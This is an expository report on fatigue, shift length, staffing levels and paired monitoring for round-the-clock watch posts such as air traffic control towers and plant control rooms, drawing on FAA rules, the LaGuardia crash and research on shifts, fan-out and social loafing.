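The requirement for 12 hours off before a midnight shift lasted one year. In July 2025, union president Daniels told members in *2026 BWS Fatigue Rules Update* (2025) that both sides had agreed to suspend it because of staffing levels and the difficulty of fitting in the longer gaps. The FAA presented the change more favorably, saying in a statement to FLYING's *FAA Modifies Rest Rules for Air Traffic Controllers* that 10 hours matched industry standards and would make it easier to staff busy evenings.

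Under a rule requiring 10 hours off between shifts, a controller can work from 5.30 a.m. to 1.30 p.m. and start a midnight shift at 11.30 the same evening. If she gets up at 4.30 a.m. and can't sleep in the afternoon, she will have been awake for 24 hours by 4.30 the next morning, in the middle of the circadian low. Under a 12-hour rule she couldn't start until 1.30 a.m., so her manager would probably have to give the shift to somebody else. Ten hours is within the panel's range of 10 to 12, but Whitaker's directive had cited the panel's advice that midnight shifts may need the longer gap.

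In 2026, US controllers must have 10 hours off between shifts, including before a midnight shift, and 12 hours off after a midnight shift. The FAA's *Basic Watch Schedules* (2025), which suspends the requirement for 12 hours off before a midnight shift, expires on 31 December 2026. The requirement should return after that unless the FAA extends the suspension.

The shortage that led to the suspension continues. The Spokesman-Review's *FAA cuts target for air traffic control staffing* reported in May 2026 that the agency had about 11,000 certified controllers, who had averaged 167 hours of overtime each in 2024. The FAA cut its staffing target from 14,633 to 12,563 and now wants controllers to spend more than five hours of each shift managing traffic, up from about four. In its plan, quoted in Fox News' *FAA unveils new air traffic controller hiring plan*, the FAA blames overtime for fatigue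 and burnout. Spending more of each shift on traffic might reduce overtime, but it also leaves less time for rest during the shift.

With its rest rule, the FAA protected the schedule and sacrificed rest, but it handled a later staffing rule differently. IBTimes UK's *New FAA 'Line Up and Wait' Rule Hits Thanksgiving* reports that since 24 November 2026, a tower may hold an aircraft on the runway to await take-off clearance only if it has a supervisor with no other duties. If the tower is short of people, it has to stop using the procedure, which may slow departures. An employer who is serious about night fatigue should decide in advance which operations will stop when there aren't enough rested people.

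### Naps, light and caffeine

Of naps, caffeine and bright light, only naps replace any lost sleep. A short nap before or during a night shift can help a watcher through the circadian low, provided she has time to wake up fully before resuming work. US controllers may get more chances to nap, as the FAA's *Relief Periods* (2026) describes a planned policy that will allow it during rest breaks when staffing and workload permit, though not in the rooms where they control aircraft. Caffeine masks sleepiness for a few hours without reducing the need for sleep, and a cup at 5 a.m. can disrupt the sleep the watcher needs at 9. Bright light increases alertness but can also shift the body clock, which helps someone on permanent nights but not someone about to return to day shifts. None of these measures makes up for a short gap before the shift or a week of poor daytime sleep, so an employer should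 not treat them as a reason to allow either.

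## Are twelve-hour shifts worse than eight-hour shifts?

Twelve-hour shifts are probably worse for one person watching a quiet screen overnight. The difference may be small for busier work, or where colleagues can relieve the watcher often, and many people who work twelve-hour shifts prefer them.

Twelve-hour shifts give people more days off and require fewer handovers than eight-hour shifts, but they also mean longer stretches on duty and less time to sleep between shifts. Suppose four people cover one post around the clock, ignoring illness and leave. Over four weeks, each person works 168 hours, either as 21 eight-hour shifts with seven days off or as 14 twelve-hour shifts with 14 days off. Each person works seven nights in both cases. The post needs 84 handovers with eight-hour shifts and 56 with twelve-hour shifts.

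### After the eighth hour

Folkard and Lombardi (2006), in *Modeling the Impact of the Components of Long Work Hours on Injuries*, combined four sets of accident data to see how risk changes during a shift. Risk was slightly raised from the second hour to the fifth, then dipped, then climbed faster and faster. The average hourly risk was 13% higher on ten-hour shifts and 27.5% higher on twelve-hour shifts than on eight-hour shifts. It differed little among shifts of about four to nine hours.

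Those averages understate the risk at the end of a long shift. If risk averages 1 over the first eight hours and 1.275 over all twelve, it must average (12 × 1.275 − 8) / 4, or about 1.8, over the last four. The same calculation with the ten-hour figure gives an average of about 2 for the eleventh and twelfth hours.

This probably explains why published figures seem to disagree. *Shift and night work and long working hours* reports that accident risk is twice as high after around twelve hours of work as after eight, which describes the risk late in the shift. *Rostering in Air Traffic Control* cites a 100% increase for twelve-hour shifts, which a reader could easily take as the increase over the whole shift.

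The curve is least certain in those last hours. Three of the four datasets are national records, one Swedish and two German, and the largest covers more than 1.2 million injuries. But most people have gone home by the tenth hour, so researchers must estimate how many are still working to calculate a rate, and any mistake in that estimate changes the result. The fourth dataset is Folkard's own combination of several small transport studies, and combining them required various assumptions. Folkard and Lombardi couldn't calculate confidence intervals for the curve, but they did check it against a study of over 12,000 men. The curve predicted 28% more risk for days of 12 to 14 hours than for days of 8 to 10 hours, and the study found 29%.

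Matre, Skogstad and colleagues (2021), in *Safety incidents associated with extended working hours*, criticized earlier reviews for relying largely on the same few studies, some of which lacked peer review or statistical analysis. Eight of the studies they accepted compared shifts of twelve hours or more with shifts of eight or less. Together these gave a relative risk of 1.24 for the longer shifts, with a confidence interval of 0.85 to 1.81, so there may be no true effect. The three studies with less risk of bias also gave 1.24, with an interval of 1.11 to 1.40. Matre and colleagues still rated the certainty of the evidence as low.

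One of those three was the Finnish hospital study, *Characteristics of working hours and the risk of occupational injuries*, which found 23% higher odds of injury on shifts of at least twelve hours. Each person was compared with themselves, so the result can't come from tougher or more careful people choosing long shifts. However, the comparison appears to be per shift, and a twelve-hour shift is 50% longer than an eight-hour one, which leaves more time to get hurt. If so, the 23% increase doesn't show any extra risk per hour.

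Risk probably rises late in a long shift, but nobody knows precisely by how much, and the evidence is about injuries, not missed alerts.

### Control rooms

Some of the most relevant evidence comes from a continuous processing plant whose control-room operators moved from eight-hour to twelve-hour rotating shifts. In *Extended workdays* (1989), researchers gave the operators short tests of performance and alertness at work, 52 of them on the old schedule and 55 on the new one. After seven months of twelve-hour shifts, the operators did worse on the tests and felt more tired.

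Rosa (1991), in *Performance, alertness, and sleep after 3.5 years of 12 h shifts*, repeated the same tests at the plant and found that the losses had persisted. Operators were also sleeping one to three hours less. After so long, these effects are hard to attribute to the schedule being new, though other changes at the plant could have contributed. The tests resembled laboratory tasks, so they don't show how many real alarms the operators would have missed.

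Other comparisons are more favourable to long shifts. *Comparison of eight and 12 hour shifts* found little difference between two groups of workers. Most of the differences favoured the twelve-hour group, though its members rated themselves less alert at certain times of day. The paper's explanation is that the order of shifts in the twelve-hour roster kept fatigue from building up. Smith, Folkard and colleagues (1998), in *Work shift duration*, reviewed the evidence on fatigue, performance, safety, sleep and health, and found it equivocal.

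Twelve-hour and eight-hour shifts are hard to compare, partly because employers who change the length of shifts usually also change the start times, the number of nights in a row and the gaps between shifts. A well-designed twelve-hour roster can easily be better than a bad eight-hour one.

An eight-hour shift does not by itself keep operators awake. In March 1987, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission learned that control-room operators at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant had been sleeping on duty, particularly on the shift from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. A week later, the commission ordered the plant to shut down. According to *Case Study*, a chapter on nuclear control rooms from the US Office of Technology Assessment, this was the first shutdown the commission had ordered because of operators' failings.

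### The police experiment

In *The Impact of Shift Length in Policing on Performance, Health*, Amendola, Weisburd and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned 326 volunteer police officers in Detroit and Arlington, Texas, to five eight-hour shifts a week, four ten-hour shifts or three twelve-hour shifts. This avoided the problem of people choosing their own schedules. The twelve-hour group also worked an eight-hour shift every second week to make up the time. After six months, the officers took simulator tests during roughly the last three hours of a shift, when any harm from a twelve-hour schedule should be most apparent.

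Shift length made no significant difference to officers' driving, shooting, handling of people in video scenarios, reaction time or results on an eye test for fatigue. But officers on twelve-hour shifts reported more sleepiness and less alertness than those on eight-hour shifts.

| Result | 8-hour shifts | 10-hour shifts | 12-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sleep per day | 7.3 hours | 7.9 hours | 7.6 hours |
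| Overtime in two weeks | 5.8 hours | 1.0 hour | 1.9 hours |

Ten-hour shifts had the best results overall. Officers who worked them slept significantly longer and were happier with their working lives than officers on eight-hour shifts. Officers on twelve-hour shifts also did better than the eight-hour group on both measures, but those differences could have been due to chance.

The lack of a performance difference offers limited reassurance for a monitoring post. Only 226 officers remained at the end of the study, too few to detect small effects, and a small rise in missed alarms could matter a great deal at a chemical plant. Patrol work is also more varied than monitoring, since officers drive around, talk to people and decide what to do next. Amendola and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier research that long shifts should not involve monotonous or solitary work, such as watching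 a stable process alone at night.

Ten-hour shifts have a practical drawback too, because they don't divide evenly into 24 hours. Covering a day takes three of them, with six hours of overlap, so the employer pays for 25% more hours. An employer who can afford that could schedule the overlap during the circadian low, so that somebody can relieve the watcher when she most needs it.

### Errors on the ward

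In two American hospital studies, one of 393 nurses and the other of 502 critical care nurses, participants kept logbooks for four weeks, recording their hours and any errors or near errors. Both studies linked the longest shifts to more errors, but Matre and colleagues rated both as having a high risk of bias.

Overtime can make planned twelve-hour shifts look more dangerous than they are. If a patient collapses at the end of a shift, the nurse stays late and is also more likely to make a mistake, so long hours and errors would go together even if she were not tired. Self-selection has the opposite effect, as it does with permanent night work, because nurses who cope badly with long shifts can leave them. Tired nurses may also fail to notice some of their own errors.

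Studies of fatigue in other health workers don't settle whether twelve-hour shifts are worse. In *Variations in Sleep, Fatigue, and Difficulty with Concentration*, emergency medical staff reported more fatigue at the end of their shifts than at the start, but the increase was no larger on 12-hour or 24-hour shifts than on eight-hour ones. However, some of them slept during the longer shifts, and sleep was associated with lower fatigue. A person overseeing a system continuously can sleep during a shift only if somebody else takes over.

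### Why people like them anyway

Workers have good reasons to want twelve-hour shifts, which give them more whole days off and fewer journeys to work, and may make child care easier to arrange. *Human reliability and plant operating efficiency* (1992) cites an industry review in which nuclear control-room operators and their managers rated twelve-hour schedules overwhelmingly positively. Amendola and colleagues list two more studies that found benefits for workers' personal lives. *Evaluation of an 8 hour versus a 12 hour shift roster* (Mitchell and Williamson, 2000) studied a power station, and *Change from an 8-hour shift to a 12-hour shift* (1998) followed 32 control-room operators at a chemical plant.

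Intensive care nurses often say they sleep better on twelve-hour shifts. *The Impact of 12‐Hour Versus 8‐Hour Shifts on Intensive Care Unit Nurses* describes a hospital where the share who felt they got enough sleep rose from 21% to 89% after a change to twelve-hour shifts. But *Sleep and well-being before and after a shift schedule change*, which tracked nurses with wearable sensors, found no significant difference in time in bed. The median was about seven hours a day on twelve-hour shifts and 6.6 on eight-hour shifts. The nurses on twelve-hour shifts still reported less stress and fatigue.

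These results can all be true, because workers rate a schedule by how it affects their whole lives, including the extra days off, while a performance test late in a shift measures how they are doing at that moment. A worker may sleep badly between two long shifts and catch up later in the week. That is a reasonable trade-off for her, but the plant still depends on her at 5 a.m. on the second night, before she has caught up.

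Supporters of long shifts can reply that operators' preferences also affect safety. If a plant imposes eight-hour shifts and its best operators leave, the rest will have to work overtime. This argument is serious where staff are scarce, but an employer should check that people would leave before relying on it.

### One post, two kinds of night

Suppose Ana lives 45 minutes from the plant and has to cover the post until 7 a.m. She could start an eight-hour shift at 11 p.m. or a twelve-hour shift at 7 p.m.

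| | 8-hour night | 12-hour night |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves home | 10.15 p.m. | 6.15 p.m. |
| Time on duty during the circadian low (2 to 6 a.m.) | hours 4 to 7 | hours 8 to 11 |
| Awake at 7 a.m. if she got up at 7 the day before | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Awake at 7 a.m. if she naps until an hour before leaving | 9¾ hours | 13¾ hours |
| Time at home before the next night | 14½ hours | 10½ hours |
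| Handovers at the post in 24 hours | 3 | 2 |

Starting at 7 p.m. means Ana can't sleep in the evening before work. Not everyone can fall asleep then, and a nap only partly makes up for a long day. Between two twelve-hour nights, she could in theory be in bed from 8.30 a.m. to 3.30 p.m. and still have time to eat and travel. But if a delivery wakes her at noon, she has little time to try to sleep again, whereas on eight-hour nights she could go back to bed at 7 p.m.

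I worry more about the morning hours of a twelve-hour night shift than the early evening, because the operator's most tired hours of work fall in the circadian low.

Long shifts require fewer nights in a row to reach the same weekly hours, which partly offsets their added risk. Folkard and Lombardi estimated the risk of a 48-hour week compared with a standard week of five eight-hour days. The risk was 41% higher for six eight-hour nights and 55% higher for four twelve-hour nights, so the twelve-hour schedule was only about 10% riskier than the eight-hour one. For day shifts, the difference was about 21%.

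Breaks could matter more than shift length or time of day. In Folkard and Lombardi's model, five twelve-hour nights with a break every two hours were safer than five twelve-hour days with a break every six. However, the model's estimate of the effect of breaks came from data from a single engineering plant, and they did not consider the model ready for general use.

An eight-hour shift is the better default when Ana works alone, the screen is quiet and a problem might last only a few seconds. It also keeps her total hours lower when something goes wrong. If her replacement is four hours late, for example, she will have worked twelve hours instead of sixteen.

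Twelve-hour shifts are easier to justify when two people can take turns at the screen, they live nearby, and the employer limits runs to two or three nights and forbids overtime afterwards. They also make more sense when each handover is long and complicated, such as during a difficult plant restart. Before switching, the employer could record how quickly and accurately watchers respond to simulated alarms, a measure used in *Alertness, performance and off-duty sleep on 8-hour and 12-hour night shifts*, a study in a simulated control room. The test should take place near the end of the second or third night, because testing at the start of the first would make either schedule look better than it is.

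## How many people does one post need?

A round-the-clock post needs just over five full-time employees if each watches alone, and eight to ten if they get proper breaks. Four people were enough in the earlier comparison of eight-hour and twelve-hour shifts only because none of them fell ill, took leave or needed relief.

### From hours to employees

A week has 168 hours. If an employer has k posts and wants b people on duty for each, it must fill 168 × k × b hours a week. An employee contracted for h hours a week who loses a share a of them to leave, sickness and training supplies h × (1 − a). The number of employees needed is therefore:

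N = 168 × k × b / (h × (1 − a))

Suppose the contract is for 40 hours a week. Six weeks of leave and public holidays, two weeks of sickness and about two and a half weeks of training add up to a fifth of the year, so a = 0.2 and each employee supplies 32 hours a week.

| Arrangement | k | b | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| One post, no relief | 1 | 1 | 5.25 |
| One post, sharing a relief person with another post | 1 | 1.5 | 7.9 |
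| One post, two people taking turns | 1 | 2 | 10.5 |
| Two posts, no relief | 2 | 1 | 10.5 |

Dividing a person's cycle of watch and break by the length of the watch gives b. Ana and Ben, who alternate half-hour watches, have b = 2, so running their rotation around the clock takes 10.5 people. Jobs that allow longer watches need less relief. In NPR's *What to know about FAA moves to fire two controllers* (2026), former controller Tom Lintner says US controllers generally work no more than two hours in position before a break. If that break lasted half an hour, b would be 1.25 and the post would need 6.6 people.

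b = 1.5 works only where three people share two posts. A plant with a single screen has to choose between one person and two, unless somebody with another job can cover breaks. It can also add the second person only at night. Eight extra hours every night takes 56 hours a week, or 1.75 employees, a third of what a second person around the clock would require.

The formula gives an average, but the number of people absent varies. If five employees are each away a fifth of the time, independently of one another, two or more will be away together about 26% of the time. When two are away, the other three each have to work 56 hours a week to keep the post covered. A manager can spread out holidays but not illness, so a small team needs either more than 5.25 employees per post or trained people it can borrow.

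### What a thin roster does

Four employees cover 128 of the 168 hours the post needs each week. The other 40 hours become overtime, so each employee averages 52.5 hours in the weeks she works. The extra hours probably cause some sickness, which leaves even more hours to cover.

Covering an absence can also shorten the time off between shifts. If the night operator calls in sick at 10 p.m., the colleague who started at 3 p.m. may have to stay until 7 a.m., working 16 hours. If she is due back at 3 that afternoon, she has only eight hours off. The manager could instead split the night at 3 a.m. between her and the morning operator, so that each works 12 hours, but the morning operator would have to get up at about 2 a.m.

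The third way to cope is to leave one person alone at night. An employer who normally has two people on duty saves 1.75 employees, and the second person's absence may go unnoticed for months because most nights are quiet. But the remaining person cannot take a break without leaving the screen unwatched, and nobody is there to wake her if she falls asleep, as happened at Reagan National. AP's *Seconds before LaGuardia crash, controller cleared the fire truck* (2026) dates the US minimum of two overnight controllers to 2018, while Infobae's *El accidente en LaGuardia reabre debate sobre seguridad nocturna en aeropuertos* (2026), drawing on New York Times reporting, puts it about 15 years ago.

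### How many systems can one person supervise?

The number of posts depends on the *span of supervision*, the number of systems assigned to one person. If a reviewer can supervise ten AI agents, then supervising 40 agents takes four posts and 21 employees, even without relief. If she can supervise only five, it takes eight posts and 42 employees. Hospitals similarly have to decide how many patients to assign to each telemetry technician, and robotaxi companies how many vehicles to assign to each remote assistant.

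Robotics researchers have a simple way to estimate the span. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start with *neglect tolerance* (NT), how long a robot can work acceptably without attention. They combine this with *interaction effort* (IE), roughly the time a person needs to get the robot going again. One robot then takes up a share IE / (IE + NT) of the person's time. The *fan-out*, the number of robots one person can operate at once, is the inverse of that share:

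FO = (IE + NT) / IE

A robot that works for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help takes up a tenth of the operator's time, so one operator can supervise ten such robots, a fan-out of ten. Designers still use this estimate. *FleetScape* (2026), which tests an interface for supervising drone fleets, used a version of it to choose fleet sizes. Each drone needed attention about once every 263 seconds. The pilot took about 5 seconds to notice that a recharged drone was ready for take-off and about 51 seconds to replan a route. Those figures imply a fan-out of roughly 9 to 12 drones.

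Employers should treat the result as an upper limit. At a fan-out of ten, the operator is always helping one robot or another and can only get to each in turn. Interaction effort also grows with the number of robots, because the operator has to remember what each was doing. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes experiments by Olsen and Wood in which adding simulated robots beyond about eight helped little, though Olsen and Wood expected that number to depend heavily on the task.

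Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that a vehicle spends waiting for help. It may wait because the operator is busy with another vehicle, or because she hasn't noticed the problem. If WT is this waiting time, the estimate becomes:

FO = NT / (IE + WT) + 1

In the example above, an average wait of one minute cuts the fan-out from 10 to 5.5.

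In an experiment to measure the waits, 12 people each supervised four simulated military aircraft in two half-hour sessions. Problems the operator hadn't noticed caused an average of 264 seconds of waiting, compared with 35 seconds for queues. Including the waits lowered the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. The reduction was 36% even for the most automated version, which armed and fired weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Only three people tested each version, so the percentages are rough, but they suggest that employers who count only the time spent fixing problems will assign people too many systems.

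### Too busy and too idle

*Utilisation* is the share of time a person spends actively working on a task. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance worsened significantly once utilisation passed 70%. With a fan-out of ten, that limit would allow seven robots. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (*Modeling workload impact in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control*, 2010) likewise found that vehicles waited longer for attention when their operators were busier.

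A busy person misses problems partly because she stays focused on the first one. One version of Cummings and Mitchell's software highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested ways to avoid them. Its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they overlooked aircraft needing immediate help.

Idleness causes misses in a different way, by letting attention drift and leading the watcher to expect no problems. *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber et al., 2019) describes a disagreement about how much this applies outside the laboratory. Hancock blames the vigilance decrement on dull laboratory displays that leave people bored and without control. Warm and colleagues think automation makes the decrement more likely even with a good display, because people who used to control the system actively now monitor it.

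The four-hour vehicle experiment somewhat supports Hancock's side, since Cummings and colleagues report that four of the five best performers were distracted more than a third of the time. But participants needed only a glance to notice problems, because the problems stayed on the screen.

Utilisation has no equally clear lower limit. The 70% limit is also uncertain for night work, and an employer would be wise to aim lower at 4 a.m. Giving an idle watcher more systems fills her quiet hours but leaves her less time for each when several fail together. It is safer to give her active work on the systems she already has, such as comparing readings or checking yesterday's log, as long as she can drop it the moment an alert arrives.

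### Why a slightly slower reviewer causes long waits

Fatigue slows people down, and in an alert queue a small slowdown can cause a large delay. Suppose one reviewer gets an average of 10 alerts an hour and needs an average of 4 minutes for each. She can handle 15 an hour, so she is busy two-thirds of the time. Standard queueing theory gives the average wait before she starts on an alert as:

wait = s × ρ / (1 − ρ)

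where s is the average handling time and ρ is her utilisation. The wait is 4 × (2/3) / (1/3), or 8 minutes. If she tires and needs 5 minutes per alert, her utilisation rises to five-sixths and the wait to 5 × (5/6) / (1/6), or 25 minutes. Her work has slowed by a quarter, and the wait has more than tripled.

| Reviewers and time per alert | Utilisation | Average wait | Alerts that wait over 10 minutes |
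|---|---|---|---|
| One, 4 minutes | 67% | 8 minutes | 29% |
| One, 5 minutes | 83% | 25 minutes | 60% |
| One, 5½ minutes | 92% | 60 minutes | 79% |
| Two, 5 minutes | 42% each | 1 minute | 2% |

When each alert takes 6 minutes, a single reviewer can no longer keep up and the queue grows without limit. Adding a second reviewer greatly shortens the wait because both are seldom busy at once.

These numbers are illustrative. The calculation assumes that alerts arrive randomly and independently at a steady average rate, and that handling times vary widely, following an exponential distribution. It also assumes that the reviewer takes alerts in order without breaks, and that no alert leaves the queue unanswered. If every alert took the same time to handle, the waits for a single reviewer would be half as long. The calculated waits are long-run averages, so a tired reviewer who starts with an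 empty queue might not reach a 25-minute average within one shift. A reviewer might also respond to a growing queue by approving alerts without reading them, which would keep the wait short but defeat the purpose of the review.

### Bursts

The assumption most likely to fail is that alerts arrive independently, because one fault can set off many alerts. Suppose a plant gets 24 alerts in an eight-hour night and each takes 4 minutes to handle. That is 96 minutes of work, or 20% utilisation, so one person appears to be more than enough.

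But suppose that a dip in the power supply sets off 12 of those alerts at once. One person would get to the last alert after 44 minutes, two people after 20, and three after 12. If any of the alerts could become dangerous after 15 minutes and nobody can tell which, the plant needs three people for that one event. On an average night, each of them would be busy for about 32 minutes.

Sorting alerts by urgency would help if the system could do it reliably. Grouping all 12 alerts into one about the power supply would also help, and either might cost less than hiring another employee.

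### Two controllers at LaGuardia

A late-night surge at New York's LaGuardia Airport shows the problem in a control tower. NTSB's *Jazz Aviation, Air Canada Express Flight 8646 Collides with Fire Truck* (2026), the US accident investigator's case page, reports that an Air Canada Express jet hit a fire truck while landing at 11.37 p.m. on 22 March 2026. Both pilots died.

Two controllers were on duty, the normal number for that shift, but Newsday (2026) reports that delays had pushed traffic after 10 p.m. to more than double the schedule. Then another aircraft declared an emergency. According to Good Morning America, the controller in charge was coordinating the response, so the other took over both the runway and ground radio frequencies. That controller cleared the truck to cross when the jet was about 100 feet up.

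In KIOS's *An air traffic controller was juggling extra roles* (2026), NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy says that investigators had no indication that fatigue was a factor in the crash. The truck had no transponder, entered the runway against red warning lights and did not trigger the tower's collision alarm. The NTSB's findings are preliminary, so they don't prove that a third controller would have prevented the crash.

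A minimum designed for one purpose may not serve another. The FAA introduced the two-person rule because controllers had fallen asleep while working alone, which is little evidence of whether two can handle a surge and an emergency together. David Riley, a former Denver controller quoted by Infobae, thinks the overnight minimum should be three. Under the assumptions above, a tower would need 1.75 more employees to meet that minimum.

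The tower wasn't badly short of staff overall either, with 33 controllers against a target of 37. Two more controllers had reportedly left about an hour early that night (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Moves To Fire LaGuardia Controllers*). Lintner told NPR that leaving early is a familiar custom, easy to justify when a controller's last break runs into the end of the shift. An employer can therefore pay for overlapping shifts and still lack the extra staff when traffic surges.

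### Setting the minimum

Former NTSB managing director Peter Goelz says in *‘Playing with fire’* (Skores and Muntean, 2026) that "you have to staff for the ultimate bad evening". Taken literally, this sets no limit on staffing, because an employer can always imagine a worse evening. Retired controller Harvey Scolnick, in the same article, calls the crash a freak accident and doesn't think combining the positions was a terrible decision.

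A workable minimum lies between these views. The employer can pick the worst emergency it considers plausible and count the jobs that people must do at the same time. At a chemical plant, one person might have to shut down a unit while another guides the fire brigade in and a third watches the rest of the plant. The post then needs three people, even if the work on an average night would keep one person busy only half the time. The third person need not sit at a screen all night if she can reach the control room in time, but a team that relies on people at home needs a separate on-call roster for them.

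The employer should also decide in advance when to keep the evening crew late. At US towers the evening supervisor makes that choice, and former FAA official Michael McCormick told The New York Times that people are naturally reluctant to stay for overtime. With a fixed trigger, such as traffic 30% above normal at 10 p.m., the supervisor would not have to argue with staff about staying. Keeping two people for an extra hour every night would take 14 staff hours a week, less than half of one employee's hours, and most sites would need it only occasionally.

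The count of jobs is a guess until somebody tests it. A plant can test it by running a simulated emergency at 4 a.m. with only the minimum crew and measuring the delay before someone is free to do each job.

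## Does a second watcher catch what the first misses?

A second watcher usually catches some of what the first misses, but less than multiplying the two watchers' miss rates would predict. In some experiments, pairs did no better than people working alone. Pairs did better when each person had to reach a separate judgement or expected feedback on their own results.

### The arithmetic of a pair

Suppose two people watch the same screen and each catches 80% of problems. If their misses are independent, so that a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely, both will miss a problem 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. Together they catch 96%. If p and q are the shares that each person catches, and either can raise the alarm alone, the pair catches:

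1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

False alarms add up the same way. The fresh watcher in the earlier example raised 50 of them over 1,000 harmless events, and two watchers like her, judging independently, would raise about 98.

Social loafing can shrink the benefit of a second watcher. If sharing the task cuts each watcher's detection rate from 80% to 60%, the pair catches 84%, only four percentage points more than one watcher alone, with twice the staff. If each watcher's rate falls below about 55%, the pair does worse than one person who feels fully responsible.

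Two watchers are more likely to miss the same problems when they are drowsy at the same time. Suppose each watcher catches 90% of problems when alert and 40% when drowsy, and is drowsy for a fifth of the shift. Each catches 80% on average, but the share that at least one of them catches depends on how much their drowsy periods overlap.

| Drowsy periods | Share of problems the pair catches |
|---|---|
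| Never at the same time | 97% |
| At unrelated times | 96% |
| Always at the same time | 92% |

When both watchers are drowsy, the pair catches only 64%. Two people who got up at the same hour and started the night shift together will probably both be drowsy at 4 a.m., when a second watcher matters most.

### People check less when a partner is checking too

Much of the evidence on pairs who monitor automation comes from the Technical University of Berlin. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), Cymek, Jahn and Manzey had 36 people run a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. The participants ordered chemicals, changed coolant and checked an automatic controller's diagnoses against the raw readings. Some did everything alone. The others believed that they shared the checking with a partner at the next workstation and that only the pair's result would count.

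People working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses (78%), while people with partners checked 85 (59%). Together, the two partners covered 125 (87%). Two people checking independently at the solo rate would have covered about 95%, so loafing removed roughly half of the possible gain. The remaining gain, from 78% to 87%, was not statistically significant, but an experiment this small could easily miss a real one.

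The pairs' lead also nearly disappeared after the first eight minutes, because people working alone began to check slightly more and people with partners slightly less. This suggests that a second watcher might add little over an eight-hour shift.

The controller in that experiment never made a mistake, so the experiment measured how much people checked, not how many failures they caught. Cymek and colleagues describe two earlier Berlin experiments, from 2007 and 2013, in which people with partners also checked less and each missed more failures. But people working alone did so well that a pair had little room to do better.

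Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments in which people monitored automation alongside other tasks, either alone or with a partner. Some partners expected only the team's performance to be evaluated, while others expected individual feedback after the session. Those who expected only a team evaluation made fewer checks and found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone, and even their combined performance was no better than one person's. Partners who expected individual feedback checked and detected failures about as well as people working alone, and as pairs they outperformed one person.

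If each person's detection rate fell by a quarter, from 80% to 60%, an independent pair should still detect 84%, slightly more than one person working alone at 80%. An experiment of this kind could hardly detect a four-point gain, so it doesn't prove that the second person was useless. But an employer paying for 5.25 extra employees to keep a second person at the post would presumably want a larger gain.

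According to Cymek and colleagues, an aviation study by Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt (2000) found that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to follow an automated aid's wrong advice or overlook a problem it hadn't flagged. A 2001 follow-up by Mosier's team also found no clear benefit from a crew. The 2000 study didn't measure how much each person checked, so it can't show whether loafing was responsible. Both crew members might also have believed the same wrong advice, in which case they would have made the same errors however hard they worked.

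Adding more people could make matters worse. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by Scott Sagan in which each extra person lowers everybody's reliability by about 15%. Crews of two or three still catch more than a single operator, but larger crews can do worse. For example, if one person catches 90% and each added person lowers everyone's individual rate by 15 percentage points, two people together catch 94%, four catch 91% and five catch only 83%.

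Tired people seem to loaf more. In the two experiments in *Social loafing under fatigue* (1998), 64 male students worked almost continuously for 20 hours without sleep. Performance deteriorated more among students working as a group than among those working individually. Group performance deteriorated less when the researchers promised to publish each member's results instead of only the group's. The Berlin experiments lasted about an hour or less, so they may underestimate how much a pair loafs near the end of a night shift.

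### Checking one after the other

Many employers have the second person check after the first has finished, as when two nurses calculate a drug dose in turn. How well this works depends heavily on what the second person can see.

*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) summarises two experiments that Cymek and Manzey published in 2022, in which people inspected chemicals while doing two other tasks. When the second inspector couldn't see the first one's verdicts, neither reduced their effort. When the second inspector could see them and the first was nearly always right, the second checked much less, found fewer defects, and didn't put the saved effort into the other tasks. In both experiments, pairs still found more defects than people working alone.

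In Cymek's 2024 experiments, participants had no other tasks. They searched 320 simulated mammograms for a hidden letter E, which appeared only 36 times among decoy Fs and visual noise. People working alone found 40% of the targets. Pairs who couldn't see each other's marks found 71%, more than the 64% expected from two independent people at the solo rate. Individually, members of these pairs found slightly more targets than people working alone, which may be chance. The pairs also raised more false alarms, three per session compared with 1.6 for people working alone.

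In the other 2024 experiment, second inspectors saw marks from a supposed partner who found every target until the marks stopped in the last quarter of the session. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors. But once the marks stopped, second inspectors found about as many targets as people working alone. A good partner did limited harm when nothing else competed for the inspectors' attention, much like reliable automation in the 1993 flight simulator experiment.

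Having a robot partner led people to miss more defects, even when they had no other tasks. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), by Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 42 students looked for defects on images of circuit boards. Half of them believed that a robot arm had already inspected the boards and marked the defects. The robot's marks were perfect for the first three-quarters of the session, and then it missed five defects. Students working with the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, while students working alone found 4.2. The difference seems to be significant only on a one-sided test, so the result needs to be replicated.

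Both groups looked at nearly the whole of each board and took about as long over it. The paper's explanation is that people with the robot kept up the movements of searching but paid less attention to what they saw. An employer who checks whether reviewers opened every file and spent long enough on it could therefore miss this lapse. Because the partner was a machine, over-trust in automation might explain the result as well as social loafing does. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*, the researchers say they expect bigger losses in longer, routine shifts with little feedback. They haven't tested this, but many night posts have shifts like that.

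### Why double reading of mammograms works

European guidelines recommend that two specialists examine every woman's X-rays in breast cancer screening. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analysed 1.12 million screenings in England, where a third reader or a group settles disagreements. The programme found 9,656 cancers, of which first readers had flagged 8,783. The remaining 9% or so were found only because someone else also read the X-rays.

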